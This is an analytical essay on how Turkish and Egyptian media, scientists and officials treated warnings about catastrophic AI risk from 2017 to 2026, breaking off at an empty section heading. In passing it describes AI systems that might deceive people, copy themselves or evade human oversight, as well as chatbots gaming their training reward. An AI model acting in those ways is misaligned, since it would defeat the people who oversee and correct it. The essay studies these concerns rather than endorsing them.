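On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, after what it called a "deliberate review process", according to DW's *Sam Altman* (2023). The board accused him of not being consistently candid with it but gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company until Sunday. Emmett Shear, a founder of the company that became the streaming service Twitch, then took over for two days. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the American education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing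 by Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to follow him there. Late on Tuesday, already Wednesday 22 November in Istanbul and Cairo, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

*What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023), published by the American news site Semafor, treated the dismissal as a dispute about safety. It began with people who worry that AI could destroy the world, and said the directors had acted for reasons "thought to be related" to the risks of AI. The evidence for this was thin, although the board's purpose made it a natural guess. Shear wrote on X during his two days in charge that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A newspaper that described the affair as a struggle for control of a company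 was therefore not necessarily hiding anything from its readers.

The Turkish examples mostly took that approach. On 21 November Daily Sabah examined whether investors could sue the board. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, said that OpenAI's structure might help to shield the directors from investors. He thought that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives companies wide freedom to make business decisions, including ones that turn out badly. The legal question was related to safety, since the structure that might protect the directors was also supposed to let them put humanity before profit. But the article ends by recalling that Apple got rid of Steve Jobs in the 1980s and took him back about a decade later. That comparison leads a reader to think of a gifted founder and an ungrateful board, and it leaves out the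 fear that AI might endanger the world, which nobody had about Apple's computers.

The next day, Daily Sabah published an article that was partly a business story and partly a personal one with a happy ending. It described the staff revolt and the attraction of Microsoft's computing power, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. It closed with a selfie that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took with employees to celebrate, and his promise that they would return "stronger & more unified than ever".

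Yeni Şafak published *OpenAI brings back ousted CEO, picks new board members* on 23 November 2023, crediting the Anadolu news agency. The headline and summary are both about appointments, and the summary identifies two of the new directors by their former posts, as co-head of the software company Salesforce and US treasury secretary. Yeni Şafak relied on agency news here, though an Islamist paper might be expected to have its own opinions about Americans who believe they are building a superhuman mind.

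A more alarming version of events came out at the same time as these articles. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that could threaten humanity, connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) covered the story in Fortune on the morning of 23 November. The link between the letter and Altman's dismissal has never been proved.

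The three Turkish articles cannot show how newspapers in Turkey handled this report. Daily Sabah last updated its second article at 5:03 p.m. on 22 November, before Reuters published its story. Yeni Şafak's article is time-stamped 9:47 the next morning, more than six hours before Hetzner's. Articles from 23 November or later would be a better test, especially in papers that subscribed to Reuters, because their editors could choose between two Reuters accounts, one about a company and the other about a danger to humanity.

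Turkish editors also had a local angle. Altman had been a guest at Bletchley, where Turkey and the other governments declared that companies like his had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Just over two weeks later, the directors who were supposed to exercise that responsibility at OpenAI tried to remove him, and all of them except Adam D'Angelo lost their seats. An editor who knew that Turkey had endorsed the declaration could have asked the ministry what it thought of relying on such companies.

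Egyptian newspapers had a much bigger story on 22 November, the day of Altman's return, because Israel and Hamas agreed to a temporary truce that Egypt had helped to negotiate.

### Why Turkey signed, and why few people heard

The Turkish government's apparent silence at home about a warning of catastrophe it had endorsed is surprising. One explanation is that signing was diplomacy with little connection to public debate. On this account, a ministry received an invitation, officials approved a text that required nothing of them, a deputy minister flew to Britain, and nobody told the newspapers because nobody had asked. This fits the evidence fairly well, but it relies on searches that found no reports, and a single ministry press release from that week would seriously weaken it. It also does not explain why Ankara chose to attend.

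Prestige is a likely motive for Turkey's signing. Britain had invited "leading AI nations", and fewer than one country in six was on the list. Turkey sat with the United States and China, and with three other Middle Eastern governments that would have attended even if Turkey had not. Britain cared about prestige too. Fortune noted complaints from British commentators that Washington had used the summit to announce its own AI safety institute, which detracted from the one Rishi Sunak had just announced. Turkey kept its place when the guest list shrank. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Turkey among the participants in the next meeting, but not Egypt or eight of the 28 countries from Bletchley. By August 2026 Turkish officials were open about wanting regional leadership in AI, as the title of Anadolu Agency's *Yapay zeka için "diplomasi trafiği" artacak, vitrin İstanbul olacak*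 suggests ("'Diplomatic traffic' for AI will increase, and Istanbul will be the showcase").

If Ankara wanted to impress Turkish voters, it is strange that no announcement turned up, since governments usually advertise their prestige. It may have cared more about how other governments saw it, and attending the summit was enough for that.

Officials may also have been worried about the technology, and they probably saw the word "catastrophic" in advance and accepted it. But the declaration required nothing of the governments that signed it, so a worried government and an indifferent one would both have endorsed it, and the signature is almost no evidence either way. Money for a testing laboratory or a law on dangerous models would be much better evidence. The closest evidence of that kind from the following months is the news in March 2024 that Turkey's national security document would mention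 AI for the first time, although that could as easily refer to drones and cyberattacks as to loss of control. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, called for countries to build a joint capacity to test frontier models and to share information about serious safety incidents, Anadolu Agency reported. That sounds like real concern, but AI was far more powerful by then, and a minister's views in 2026 are a poor guide to what a deputy minister thought at Bletchley.

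## 2017 to mid-2026: what Turkish and Egyptian scientists said about the danger

The Turkish reports on the 2023 warnings and the Bletchley summit quoted American researchers and British ministers, but hardly any Turkish scientists. The few statements found from scientists working in Turkey or Egypt mostly suggest that they did not share the fear of extinction. None of them argued that AI was likely to wipe out humanity, although one said that nobody could entirely rule out AI gaining control over people, and another asked whether it might become a "new master". The clearest argument that AI could cause extinction came from a popular-science website. Everyone with a Turkish or Egyptian name found among the signatories of the extinction statement worked abroad.

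The evidence is unevenly spread over time. The fullest interviews date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and several later statements are undated. Very little of the evidence comes from Egypt.

### The doubts of 2017

In May 2017 the Turkish technology magazine Digital Age (2017) asked two computer scientists whether AI was a threat to humanity. Sanem Sarıel, who builds robots at Istanbul Technical University, said it was not. People could misuse AI, like most technologies, but she thought people could also prevent this, so she was no more afraid of AI than of people. She wanted researchers to follow ethical rules and build systems that would not harm humanity, as in the robot laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Her laboratory was already working on a modest version of this, with robots that notice their own mistakes and learn not to repeat them or damage their surroundings.

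Sarıel assumed that humans would stay in control, which the signatories of the extinction statement dispute. Her assumption was reasonable for the robots in her laboratory. Asimov's fiction is weak support for it, though, because in many of his stories robots obey the laws with unwelcome results. She also told the magazine that AI was not yet good enough at visual art or original writing, though she expected progress. That was a fair description in 2017 and for about five years afterwards.

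Esra Erdem of Sabancı University, the magazine's other expert, attributed the fear partly to science fiction and partly to the visible social and economic effects of new technology. She said people had worried about every groundbreaking technology and learned to live with it by steering its development. But she concluded that scientists should study the problems in advance and prepare strategies. The signatories of the pause letter wanted a six-month pause for much the same purpose.

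Boğaziçi University's *Future nightmare of humanity is not evil robots, it's unemployment* is an interview with three computer engineering professors, Levent Akın, Ethem Alpaydın and Cem Say. It is undated, but the questions refer to a scare over two Facebook chatbots and a public disagreement between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both from the summer of 2017.

The press reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. Akın and Say explained that researchers had been training the programs to haggle and rewarded them for good bargains but not for correct English. The programs' English therefore drifted into something no person would write, until the researchers changed the training to require proper English. Akın called the newspaper story fabricated, and Alpaydın said the media had exaggerated it.

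The incident was harmless, but the programs did what their makers had rewarded instead of what they had intended, and the argument for existential risk begins with this kind of failure. These researchers noticed the problem and fixed it, which could be much harder with a system more capable than they are.

The professors gave different reasons for their calm. Akın gave a technical one, saying that every AI application had one clear purpose, so a chess program could not diagnose patients, and that nobody could build human-level systems with the techniques of the time. He thought the danger came from people with bad intentions, and suggested a higher "ethical" system that would check each action first as one safeguard. His point about single purposes no longer holds, since one language model can now discuss a chess position, answer medical questions and write software. People still propose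 safeguards like his, but they work only if the checking system judges correctly and the other system cannot bypass it.

Alpaydın distrusted the people giving the warnings. He thought Musk and Zuckerberg were each speaking from their own company's point of view, an early and mild version of the charge that the warnings are hype. He saw "no reason whatsoever" to fear that robots would destroy humanity, but he thought AI and other technologies might cause unprecedented unemployment, followed by famines and mass migration. Akın also named unemployment as the worst case, but believed planning could prevent it.

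Say was the most careful. He considered the existential risk "negligibly small in the near future", which leaves the more distant future open. He also remarked that at least one of the two company heads had to be "awfully wrong" about AI's potential, without saying which. In the same summer he gave an interview to the Turkish service of the Australian broadcaster SBS. Ozuner (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence with Prof. Cem Say*, summarised his message as being that machines can be more intelligent than humans. The two statements are compatible, because Say accepted an important premise of the argument for existential risk but did not think the danger was close.

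### Whether the sceptics changed their minds

Much of this reasoning applied only for a limited time. Akın relied on the techniques of 2017, and Say spoke only of the near future. A scientist who held these views had good reason to reconsider them after the release of ChatGPT, and could have become worried without contradicting the old interview. Alpaydın's concern for jobs and Sarıel's trust in human control depended less on the state of the technology.

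No later statement on the subject by any of the five turned up. The closest is a television discussion on 20 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Deniz Yuret, a computer scientist at Koç University in Istanbul, wrote in *Teke Tek Bilim Programı* (2022) that he had talked about AI on Habertürk TV with Say and Şeyda Ertekin of Middle East Technical University. His post lists the guests and links to the video, but does not include what anyone said about danger.

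Yuret's blog has a list of other blogs that includes Less Wrong, an English-language forum where people have argued about extinction from AI for well over a decade, and Astral Codex Ten, whose American author often writes about the same subject. Yuret had therefore very probably come across the argument, but he may not have agreed with it.

We therefore do not know whether ChatGPT changed the minds of Turkey's best-known AI professors. An interview from 2017 is weak evidence of what Say or Sarıel thought of GPT-4, and a newspaper that quoted such an interview in 2023 as a reply to the extinction statement would have misled its readers.

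### Evrim Ağacı's case for extinction

Evrim Ağacı ("Tree of Evolution"), a popular-science website founded in 2010, published the most direct Turkish argument for the danger on 3 January 2024. Köse's article, *Yapay Genel Zeka, Türümüzün ve Medeniyetimizin Sonu Olabilir!* ("Artificial general intelligence could be the end of our species and our civilisation!"), is the third in a series on AI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most things a human mind can. The second article argues that controlling a superintelligence may be impossible, and the fourth is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values.

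Mücahid Köse, whom the site lists simply as a writer, asks readers to imagine a conscious "alien" intelligence that has a will of its own and improves itself by rewriting its code. He says such a mind would be more dangerous than a visitor from space because it would have learned about human wishes and needs during training. It could predict how people would react and manipulate them from its first moment. Köse points out that AI already beats the best players at chess, poker and Go, and says it is now mastering the "game of humanity". He claims that AGI, like every intelligent creature from insects to whales, will act in its own interest.

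The comparison with animals is the weakest step. Animals look after themselves because natural selection favoured ancestors that did, and AI systems have no such history. The usual argument for existential risk doesn't depend on this comparison or on machines being conscious. Köse's point about manipulation is stronger, because a system trained on a vast amount of human writing has plenty of material about what people want and fear, while a visitor from space would begin with none.

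The page's illustration was made with DALL-E 3, an image generator, and the site credits AI with the summary at the top, which warns of existential risks. A counter on the page, apparently of views, stood at 4,561 at some point in 2026 or later, which would be a small audience compared with a national newspaper's.

In *Yapay Zeka Regüle Edilmezse Nasıl En Büyük Felaketimiz Olabilir?* ("How could AI become our greatest catastrophe if nobody regulates it?"), Köse presents the same danger through Yoshua Bengio, whom the article introduces as one of the fathers of modern AI. Evrim Ağacı gave Turkish readers an argument and a famous name, but neither headline mentions an expert from a Turkish university.

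### Other Turkish academics

Burhan Pektaş, head of computer engineering at Üsküdar University in Istanbul, came closest among Turkish academics to the signatories' position. In the university's undated *Artificial Intelligence could pose a real threat*, he says that nobody can entirely rule out AI gaining control over people or harming them. He calls for global cooperation and for ethical standards to develop faster. But he adds that current systems work towards goals that people have set and "cannot create their own objectives".

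That qualification is less reassuring than it seems. The standard argument assumes only a machine that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone gave it, and programs that carry out long tasks already choose many of theirs. Pektaş may have meant only that today's systems have no wish to rule anyone, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. The university's headline called the danger a "real threat", though he had said only that it "cannot be excluded".

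Üsküdar University also published a summary of a talk by Geoffrey Hinton. The university acknowledged that AI might become one of humanity's greatest threats, but concluded that people should guide the technology rather than ban it. It called Hinton's view of the future "hopeful yet cautious".

Bilim ve Teknik, a monthly magazine from the state research council TÜBİTAK, reaches many people who never read computer science papers. In its October issue, Bilim ve Teknik (2024) compared the approach of AGI to the eve of an age when explorers found new continents, with exciting possibilities and frightening uncertainties about jobs, privacy, security and human identity. Another instalment, Bilim ve Teknik (2025), discussed unemployment and inequality, and warned that people who rely on AGI for every decision might lose the habit of critical thinking.

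In January 2025 the computer engineer Gürkan Caner Birer wrote *Yapay Genel Zekâya Giden Teknoloji, Tekillik ve Etik Kaygılar* ("The technology leading to AGI, the singularity and ethical concerns") for the magazine. Birer (2025) asks how people could produce "ethical robots" and begins, like Sarıel eight years earlier, with Asimov's laws. These articles took the idea of human-level AI seriously, which Akın had not, but the dangers the magazine emphasised were familiar from the Boğaziçi interview.

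Television shows a similar preference for immediate problems. In October 2024 Erkan Saka, a media scholar, discussed AI on Habertürk TV. *My Sunday morning appearance at Habertürk TV on AI* (Saka, 2024) includes notes on about five minutes in which he moved from protecting personal data to the harm done by blocking websites, and then to TÜBİTAK's work on Turkish-language models. Turkey had blocked the chat service Discord earlier that month, so bans were topical. Extinction may have come up elsewhere in the programme.

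The most recent example is from May 2026, when the cognitive scientist and philosopher Güven Güzeldere announced a talk at Akbank Sanat, an arts centre in Istanbul. Güzeldere (2026) called models like ChatGPT more powerful than any earlier tools and said that people did not have the luxury of ignoring them. He named reliability and explainability as serious problems, and worried about how much authority users give the models' answers. A similar difficulty had led the governments at Bletchley to warn of catastrophe, whereas Güzeldere's concern was trust. Both may be right, since a system that nobody can explain could mislead one user today and cause a far larger accident later.

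### Moustafa Hussein Kamel and Mo Gawdat

Only one text by a scientist working in Egypt was found, an undated essay titled *Artificial Intelligence Humanity’s Loyal Servant-or Its New Master* by Moustafa Hussein Kamel, a professor at Cairo University and former environment minister. Kamel notes that modern systems learn from huge amounts of data and make decisions with little or no human input. He asks whether people are about to hand control to a digital entity that could become "a new master of the world", and whether they are voluntarily giving up part of their authority to systems that neither think nor feel as they do.

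Kamel uses "existential risk" in a subheading, with a question mark, but never describes human extinction. The paragraph below it is mostly about how people choose to use AI, which could become a tool of domination if nobody checks it or if its owners seek only commercial or military gain. He proposes regulation that holds developers and users accountable. The worry about surrendering authority is closer to the scientists' warning. People could gradually lose their say, without any rebellion by machines, if they kept leaving decisions to software that performed better than they did.

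The essay does not settle whether AI is only a tool. Kamel first writes that the view of machines as mere tools is "rapidly fading", but he concludes that AI is a tool and a mirror of human intentions, which people can either use well or "mismanage" into a tyrant. The difference matters because the danger would come from the owners of a mere tool, whereas good intentions may not be enough if AI is becoming more than that. It is also unclear who read the essay, which appeared in English on the website Greenfue. No Egyptian newspaper or programme was found that quoted it.

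Mo Gawdat is much better known abroad. He was born in Egypt, trained as an engineer and became chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. He is also an author, but not an AI researcher. In his book *Scary Smart* (2021), he argued that AI was certain to come, would become more intelligent than people, and would cause harm along the way. He thought machines would learn their values from how people behave, so he told readers to act like good parents towards them. In June 2023, within days of the extinction statement, he said on the British podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that the situation was "beyond an emergency" and a bigger problem than climate change.

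Gawdat's views differ in part from those of the signatories. He has blamed greedy and power-hungry people more than machines for the harm he expects, and has suggested that very intelligent machines might eventually run things better than people. A signatory worried about loss of control would see machines running things as the danger. His advice is also hard to assess, because training data and developers' choices shape a model far more than one polite user can.

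The searches found no Egyptian coverage of Gawdat, so how the country's media used him is unknown. They very likely did cover him, since an Egyptian who reached such a senior position at Google is an obvious guest for a Cairo talk show.

### Who signed the extinction statement

A signature is firmer evidence of someone's view than an interview because it shows that they accepted a particular sentence. The Center for AI Safety verified signatories of the extinction statement through email confirmation or personal contact. An October 2024 copy of its list contains several hundred names, none of them listed with an organization in Turkey or Egypt. The copy ends with a "Show More" button, so it may be incomplete.

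Nine people on the list have names that suggest a Turkish or Egyptian background, and all of them work elsewhere.

| Signatory | Position given by the Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|
| Erol Gelenbe | Professor, Polish Academy of Sciences |
| Sinan Aral | Professor of management, MIT |
| Atılım Güneş Baydin | Lecturer in machine learning, University of Oxford |
| Tolga Birdal | Assistant professor, Imperial College London |
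| Erdem Bıyık | Assistant professor of computer science, University of Southern California |
| Ersin Uzun | Professor and head of a cybersecurity institute, Rochester Institute of Technology |
| Mohamed Elmasry | Emeritus professor of computer engineering, University of Waterloo |
| Gamaleldin Elsayed | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Yasser Ibrahim | Senior vice-president for AI research, Axon |

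The Center for AI Safety does not record where signatories were born, and names are a poor guide to nationality. Ibrahim, for example, is common across the Arab world. The table may include people with no connection to Egypt or Turkey, and it will miss people from either country whose names don't suggest it. Even so, the table makes it unlikely that a Turkish or Egyptian background alone keeps scientists from taking the risk seriously.

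The absence of anyone at a Turkish institution is harder to explain by chance. At least ten people at Spanish universities signed, and Turkey has a larger population than Spain and about 200 universities. But people do not sign independently of one another. At one point in the list, nine of eleven consecutive names belong to people at the University of Toronto, which suggests that colleagues told one another about the statement or that someone invited them together. One enthusiastic professor in Ankara or Cairo might have brought in several signatures.

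Nobody has searched the pause letter's much longer list of signatories for this comparison, so the number from Turkish and Egyptian institutions is unknown. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each name. It marks a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as direct contact with the person. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That list would be a better test of opinion after ChatGPT.

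### Why so few spoke up

Honest disagreement explains the 2017 interviews well enough. Akın, Alpaydın and Say gave reasons, and many Western computer scientists would have agreed with them that year. It explains less about 2023, when some of those reasons no longer applied and Western opinion had split. If Turkish and Egyptian scientists had all considered the new models and rejected the warning, at least a few would probably have said so publicly. Their silence could just as easily reflect indifference or lack of time.

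Another possible reason is that few researchers in either country work on the most advanced models, so they cannot test unreleased systems or hear colleagues discuss how those systems behave. Elsayed, at Google DeepMind, was much better placed. But this cannot be the whole reason, because scientists signed from Ho Chi Minh City, Manila, Bogotá and Johannesburg, none of which had a laboratory comparable to OpenAI. Several other signatories do not work in computing at all.

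Local priorities have better support, since some of the scientists mentioned them. Alpaydın wanted Turkey to stop copying other countries' debates. He thought that robots to replace workers made sense in Japan, where birth rates were low, but that Turkey, with its high unemployment, needed AI that made workers more capable. He also thought translation software would be more useful to Turks than robot tour guides. A much later example is Haberler's *Uzmanından yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) ("AI warning from an expert"), in which Gaye Gencer, a business professor at Yeditepe University, warns that countries that are late to adopt AI will be left imitating others.

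Local priorities are a reason to talk about something else, but not to think the warning is false, because a country can have urgent problems of its own and still share a global one. They also do not explain why nobody signed, because supporting a one-sentence statement by email takes a few minutes and does not stop anyone from working on Turkish translation.

Turkish scientists have more reason to fear punishment for signing than scientists in most countries that had signatories, because Turkish academics have been tried over a petition. In January 2016 more than a thousand of them signed a text against military operations in Kurdish towns, and prosecutors later charged hundreds with terrorist propaganda. In 2019 Article 19, a London-based freedom-of-expression organisation, supported an international campaign for Füsun Üstel and other convicted academics. The Constitutional Court ruled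 that July that such convictions violated freedom of expression, but by then many signatories had lost their jobs. Someone who had watched this happen might hesitate to sign any public statement.

Yet academics in Turkey kept signing petitions. In March 2022, according to Bianet, 1,000 academics and 35 institutions from Turkey and abroad signed one supporting the protests at Boğaziçi University, where staff and students opposed rectors appointed by the president. That was a far riskier subject than AI. The extinction statement criticised no Turkish official, and five months later the government endorsed a milder warning. Fatih Altaylı, who hosted the 2022 discussion with Say and Yuret, went to jail in June 2025, but for remarks about Erdoğan. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed the extinction statement, although China punishes political dissent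 severely.

In Egypt, academics have reason to be even more careful. Italian prosecutors accuse Egyptian security officers of abducting Giulio Regeni, a doctoral student who was researching trade unions in Cairo and whose body was found in 2016. But the dangers of AI are a much less sensitive subject there than trade unions. No case turned up of a scientist in either country who suffered for warning about AI.

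A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone asked the scientists. Global Voices' *Lion or mosquito* (2024), an article on the AI debate in Turkey, complained of a "lack of expert knowledge in public discourse" and called for more critical discussion by people who understand the technology. The 2022 television programme showed that Turkey had such people. In 2017 a magazine and a university put the question directly to Sarıel, Erdem and the three Boğaziçi professors and got clear answers. The journalists who wrote the surviving Turkish reports on the pause letter and the extinction statement quoted none of them.

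## 2024 to mid-2026: whether the warnings entered official speech

Between 2024 and mid-2026, Turkish officials spoke fairly often about the dangers of AI, mostly meaning faked videos, biased software, accidents and the risk of falling behind other countries. None of the Turkish speeches, presentations and forewords discussed here mentions human extinction or Turkey's endorsement at Bletchley of a warning about "catastrophic" harm. The closest any official came to discussing loss of control was a question about a fast-firing gun. The searches found no comparable Egyptian statements.

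### The later summits

In May 2024 Turkey endorsed a plainer warning than the Bletchley one, in a joint statement by ministers from 27 countries at the AI summit in Seoul. Egypt was not among them. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from AI systems able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. At Bletchley the governments had written only of "unintended issues of control". Turkish officials who wanted to explain loss of control to the public now had a fairly clear description that their government had already approved.

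It is less clear whether Turkey or Egypt joined the statements issued at the next two summits, because no list of signatories was found for the Paris statement of February 2025 or the New Delhi declaration of February 2026.

### A minister's call for global rules

Mehmet Fatih Kacır, the Turkish minister of industry and technology, called for a "unified, transparent and globally coordinated approach" to regulating AI on 4 September 2024. His ministry had sent a deputy minister to Bletchley ten months earlier. He may have cited that precedent, but Daily Sabah's *Turkish minister urges global regulation to prevent AI misuse* (2024) does not mention Bletchley, Seoul, catastrophe or loss of control.

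The dangers named in the report are deepfakes, misinformation and AI's possible use as "a tool for cultural dominance and digital fascism". Kacır also complained that much of the progress came from private companies that sought profit without "a direct responsibility to the public". The signatories of the pause letter also distrusted the race between companies, but they feared that humans would lose control of AI, while Kacır seems to have feared the power it would give to whoever controlled it.

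This is partly because Kacır was speaking in Istanbul to an association of Balkan news agencies, at a conference on AI and the media, where faked video was the natural subject. His speech is therefore weak evidence of what he thought about other dangers. Anadolu hosted the conference and also wrote the report that Daily Sabah printed.

### What members of parliament heard

Turkey's parliament, the Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi (TBMM), ran a research commission on AI from January to May 2025. Its official title covers both the "gains" of AI and measures against the risks in its use. The chairman, Fatih Dönmez of the ruling AK Party, said the top priority was for AI to develop and operate "in accordance with our common values" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Parliament's AI commission holds inaugural meeting*).

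On 3 February the commission visited TÜBİTAK, the state research council. TBMM's *TÜBİTAK Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025) ("Minutes of the working visit to TÜBİTAK in Ankara") records Dönmez's promise to assess the risks of AI, "if there are any" (*varsa*). The phrase was odd coming from the chairman of a commission with "risks" in its title, though *varsa* can be an empty courtesy in Turkish.

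Mehmet Haklıdır, the director of TÜBİTAK's AI institute, then told the members that AI able to think like a person was still mathematically far away and that the forecast was 2040. He knew that OpenAI's founder had called it very close and that Anthropic's chief executive had spoken of five or six years, but in his experience such claims had little behind them. He thought the companies presented the goal as near to sustain investment.

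This resembles the hype charge, but it concerns dates rather than extinction. A company may benefit from predicting an early date, but that does not show that the true date is distant. 2040 is not especially reassuring either, since a parliament considering new laws ought to care about a danger 15 years away. Progress since the visit has also made the forecast look too late.

Haklıdır supported his view with a picture of a battered suspension bridge that he shows to students. Most say they would not cross it, although hardly any of them have crossed one like it. He argued that people sense the danger by intuition, and that AI did not yet have the mathematics to do the same. The example was already out of date, because by early 2025 chatbots that accept photographs could describe a broken bridge as unsafe. He said superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human intelligence, was perhaps thousands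 of times harder to reach than human-level AI, but gave no basis for the figure. The threat he went on to answer was unemployment. He said that every industrial revolution had caused the same worry, and that AI would strengthen workers rather than replace them.

No reporters heard Haklıdır say this, because Dönmez had thanked the press and continued with only the delegation before Haklıdır began. The clearest official statement of the accusation of hype therefore reached the public only through the minutes.

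### The presidency's list of dangers

The next day, Yusuf Tancan, acting head of the presidency's Digital Transformation Office, gave the commission a broad account of the benefits and risks of AI. According to TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the commission's journal of minutes, he began by saying that AI has no feelings, consciousness or will. He described it as a statistical model that makes decisions in a much simpler way than a person does.

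A few minutes later he told the members that AI could make decisions nobody had foreseen, and showed a video of a self-driving Uber car hitting a cyclist. Together, these two points come close to the argument for existential risk, which also does not require a machine with a will of its own, but Tancan used them to raise a question of law. Ednan Arslan, a member for İzmir, called out to ask who would bear the penalty. Tancan agreed that this was one of the questions ahead, and listed the inattentive driver, the company that wrote the software, and perhaps the people who had inspected it as possible answers.

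His second example was a young Belgian who took his own life after talking with ChatGPT about climate change. (The chatbot was actually Eliza, on an app called Chai.) He also mentioned biased hiring, attackers who corrupt training data, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes in elections. But the danger he described for whole countries was failing to keep up with the transformation, which he said would lead to a "difficult future".

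Tancan said that binding international agreements against the misuse of AI looked unavoidable because AI crosses borders. That is more than the governments at Bletchley had promised. Yet when he listed the forums where Turkey worked on such rules, he named the OECD, the United Nations, the G20, NATO and the Global Partnership on AI, but not Bletchley or Seoul.

Tancan may have left out Bletchley because the other bodies gave Turkish officials something to report, such as committee seats, projects and drafts, whereas Bletchley had given them a text and an invitation to the next meeting. Rivalry between departments is a less likely reason. The Ministry of Industry and Technology had gone to Bletchley and Tancan worked for the presidency, but he credited the same ministry with joining a group of countries that supports the G7's Hiroshima process on the safety of general-purpose AI.

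During questions, Yunus Emre, a member for Istanbul, complained that the office's section on cooperation with individual countries was very thin. He said he would have expected to see joint work with British centres such as the Turing Institute. Şeyma Özcan, the office's head of international relations, agreed, but said few countries had such arrangements because they did not yet mean the same thing by words like "transparency". Nobody in the exchange mentioned the summit that Britain had hosted 15 months earlier.

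Özcan's example was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which she had helped to negotiate. The negotiators spent four rounds of talks, a full year, on whether the same principles should apply to companies as to public bodies. Turkey and the European Union wanted the same principles for both. The United States, Canada, Britain, Israel and Japan wanted to treat companies separately, and the compromise let each country choose. Turkey had not yet signed the convention, though Tancan said it soon would. Still, a year of argument is better evidence of official concern than the signature at Bletchley. But the concern was about discrimination and basic rights, and a company could respect both while building a system it could not control.

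### A gun that fires every six milliseconds

Sevilay Çelenk, a member of parliament for Diyarbakır, asked how Turkey could make AI support democratic citizenship. After attending NATO and Council of Europe assemblies, she wondered whether states or companies were running the wars in the Middle East.

Özcan replied that the most important of the big risks were fake news, propaganda and deepfakes. She then said that NATO's data and AI board, where she represented Turkey, had missed its two-year target for writing a certification standard for responsible military AI, because soldiers need exact rules and the principles were abstract. She asked the members to imagine an AI-supported weapon that fires every six milliseconds. Officials always say that such systems must remain under human control, she said, but the real question was how anyone could supervise this one.

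Özcan's gun poses a real problem of control, and one that is easier to picture than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The scientists feared a system that would oppose its supervisors, while the gun would act too fast for them. The practical result could still be similar, because in both cases people would be formally in charge of something they could not stop in time.

The members did not pursue it. Dönmez asked for shorter answers because parliament's general assembly was sitting at the same time, and he declared the question answered, probably just to save time.

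### The ethics hearing

The scientists' warning was more likely to come up at the commission's meeting on ethics, on 11 March. The first speaker was Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, who joined by video from Tokyo. On 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter made headlines, her organisation had asked American regulators to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. She was probably the person invited to Ankara who was most likely to bring up the events of that spring.

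She did mention March 2023, but as the month she told the US Congress that America was not ready for AI. In TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025) for the ethics hearing, she says much the same about Turkey. Her reason was that AI already makes decisions about people without their knowing when or how. She asked the members whether they could say who had used their data to decide something about them that day, which she could not say about herself.

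Her main example was the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm wrongly marked thousands of people, mostly immigrants, as fraudsters. Families went bankrupt or broke apart, and the government eventually resigned. Officials could have switched the algorithm off at any time, so this was not loss of control in the scientists' sense. But the scandal does suggest that the ability to switch a system off gives little protection when the people in charge trust it.

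Hickok also told the members that AI does not appear by itself, and that people decide where to use it and whose values it serves. This was useful advice for a commission preparing laws, because a legislator can require an audit of a tax algorithm now, and the Dutch case shows what may happen without one. But her explanation that a statistical model does not decide anything by itself would also have made the phrase "nonhuman minds" in the pause letter sound confused, and she did not tell the members why some leading researchers disagreed.

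Tancan, Özcan, Haklıdır and Hickok did not warn the commission about extinction, and none of them cited Geoffrey Hinton, but they were only a few of its speakers. TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025) for 13 May records a thirteenth and last meeting, and the hearings also covered health, the economy, law, farming and the arts, so someone may well have raised extinction on another day. If so, it does not seem to have become a main theme. Gün + Partners' *Works on Artificial Intelligence in Türkiye*, a law firm's summary of the hearings, highlights risks in health care, law and recruitment, and the effects of the digital world on children, though such a summary would easily omit one member's passing question.

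### The commission in the press

Kacır's 2024 speech had led to a headline about danger, but the reports on the commission put national opportunity first. In February 2025 Dönmez promised what Daily Sabah, in a story written with Anadolu, called a "vision document" on strengthening the country's AI ecosystem.

The parliamentary commission's draft report ran to 860 pages. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally* opens with the commission's argument that Turkey could become a leading power in AI if it planned well. The next paragraph lists its proposals for a Turkish AI law, a national AI authority and a permanent parliamentary commission. All three could help prevent harm, so an editor could have written an equally accurate headline about a parliament that wanted new controls on a risky technology.

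The newspaper's emphasis came from the commission's report itself. TMMOB (2026), the union of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers, read the report in much the same way and objected to it. In an assessment dated 1 April 2026, it complained that the commission had looked at AI mainly in terms of economic growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency, and had not properly examined the "structural risks". By these it meant risks to work, professional independence, privacy, gender equality, peace and public oversight. The list covers dangers that unions already knew how to fight, and it too omits extinction.

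These are English-language reports, and few of them. Turkish-language papers with an interest in labour or civil liberties may have led with the risks.

### The action plan of 2026

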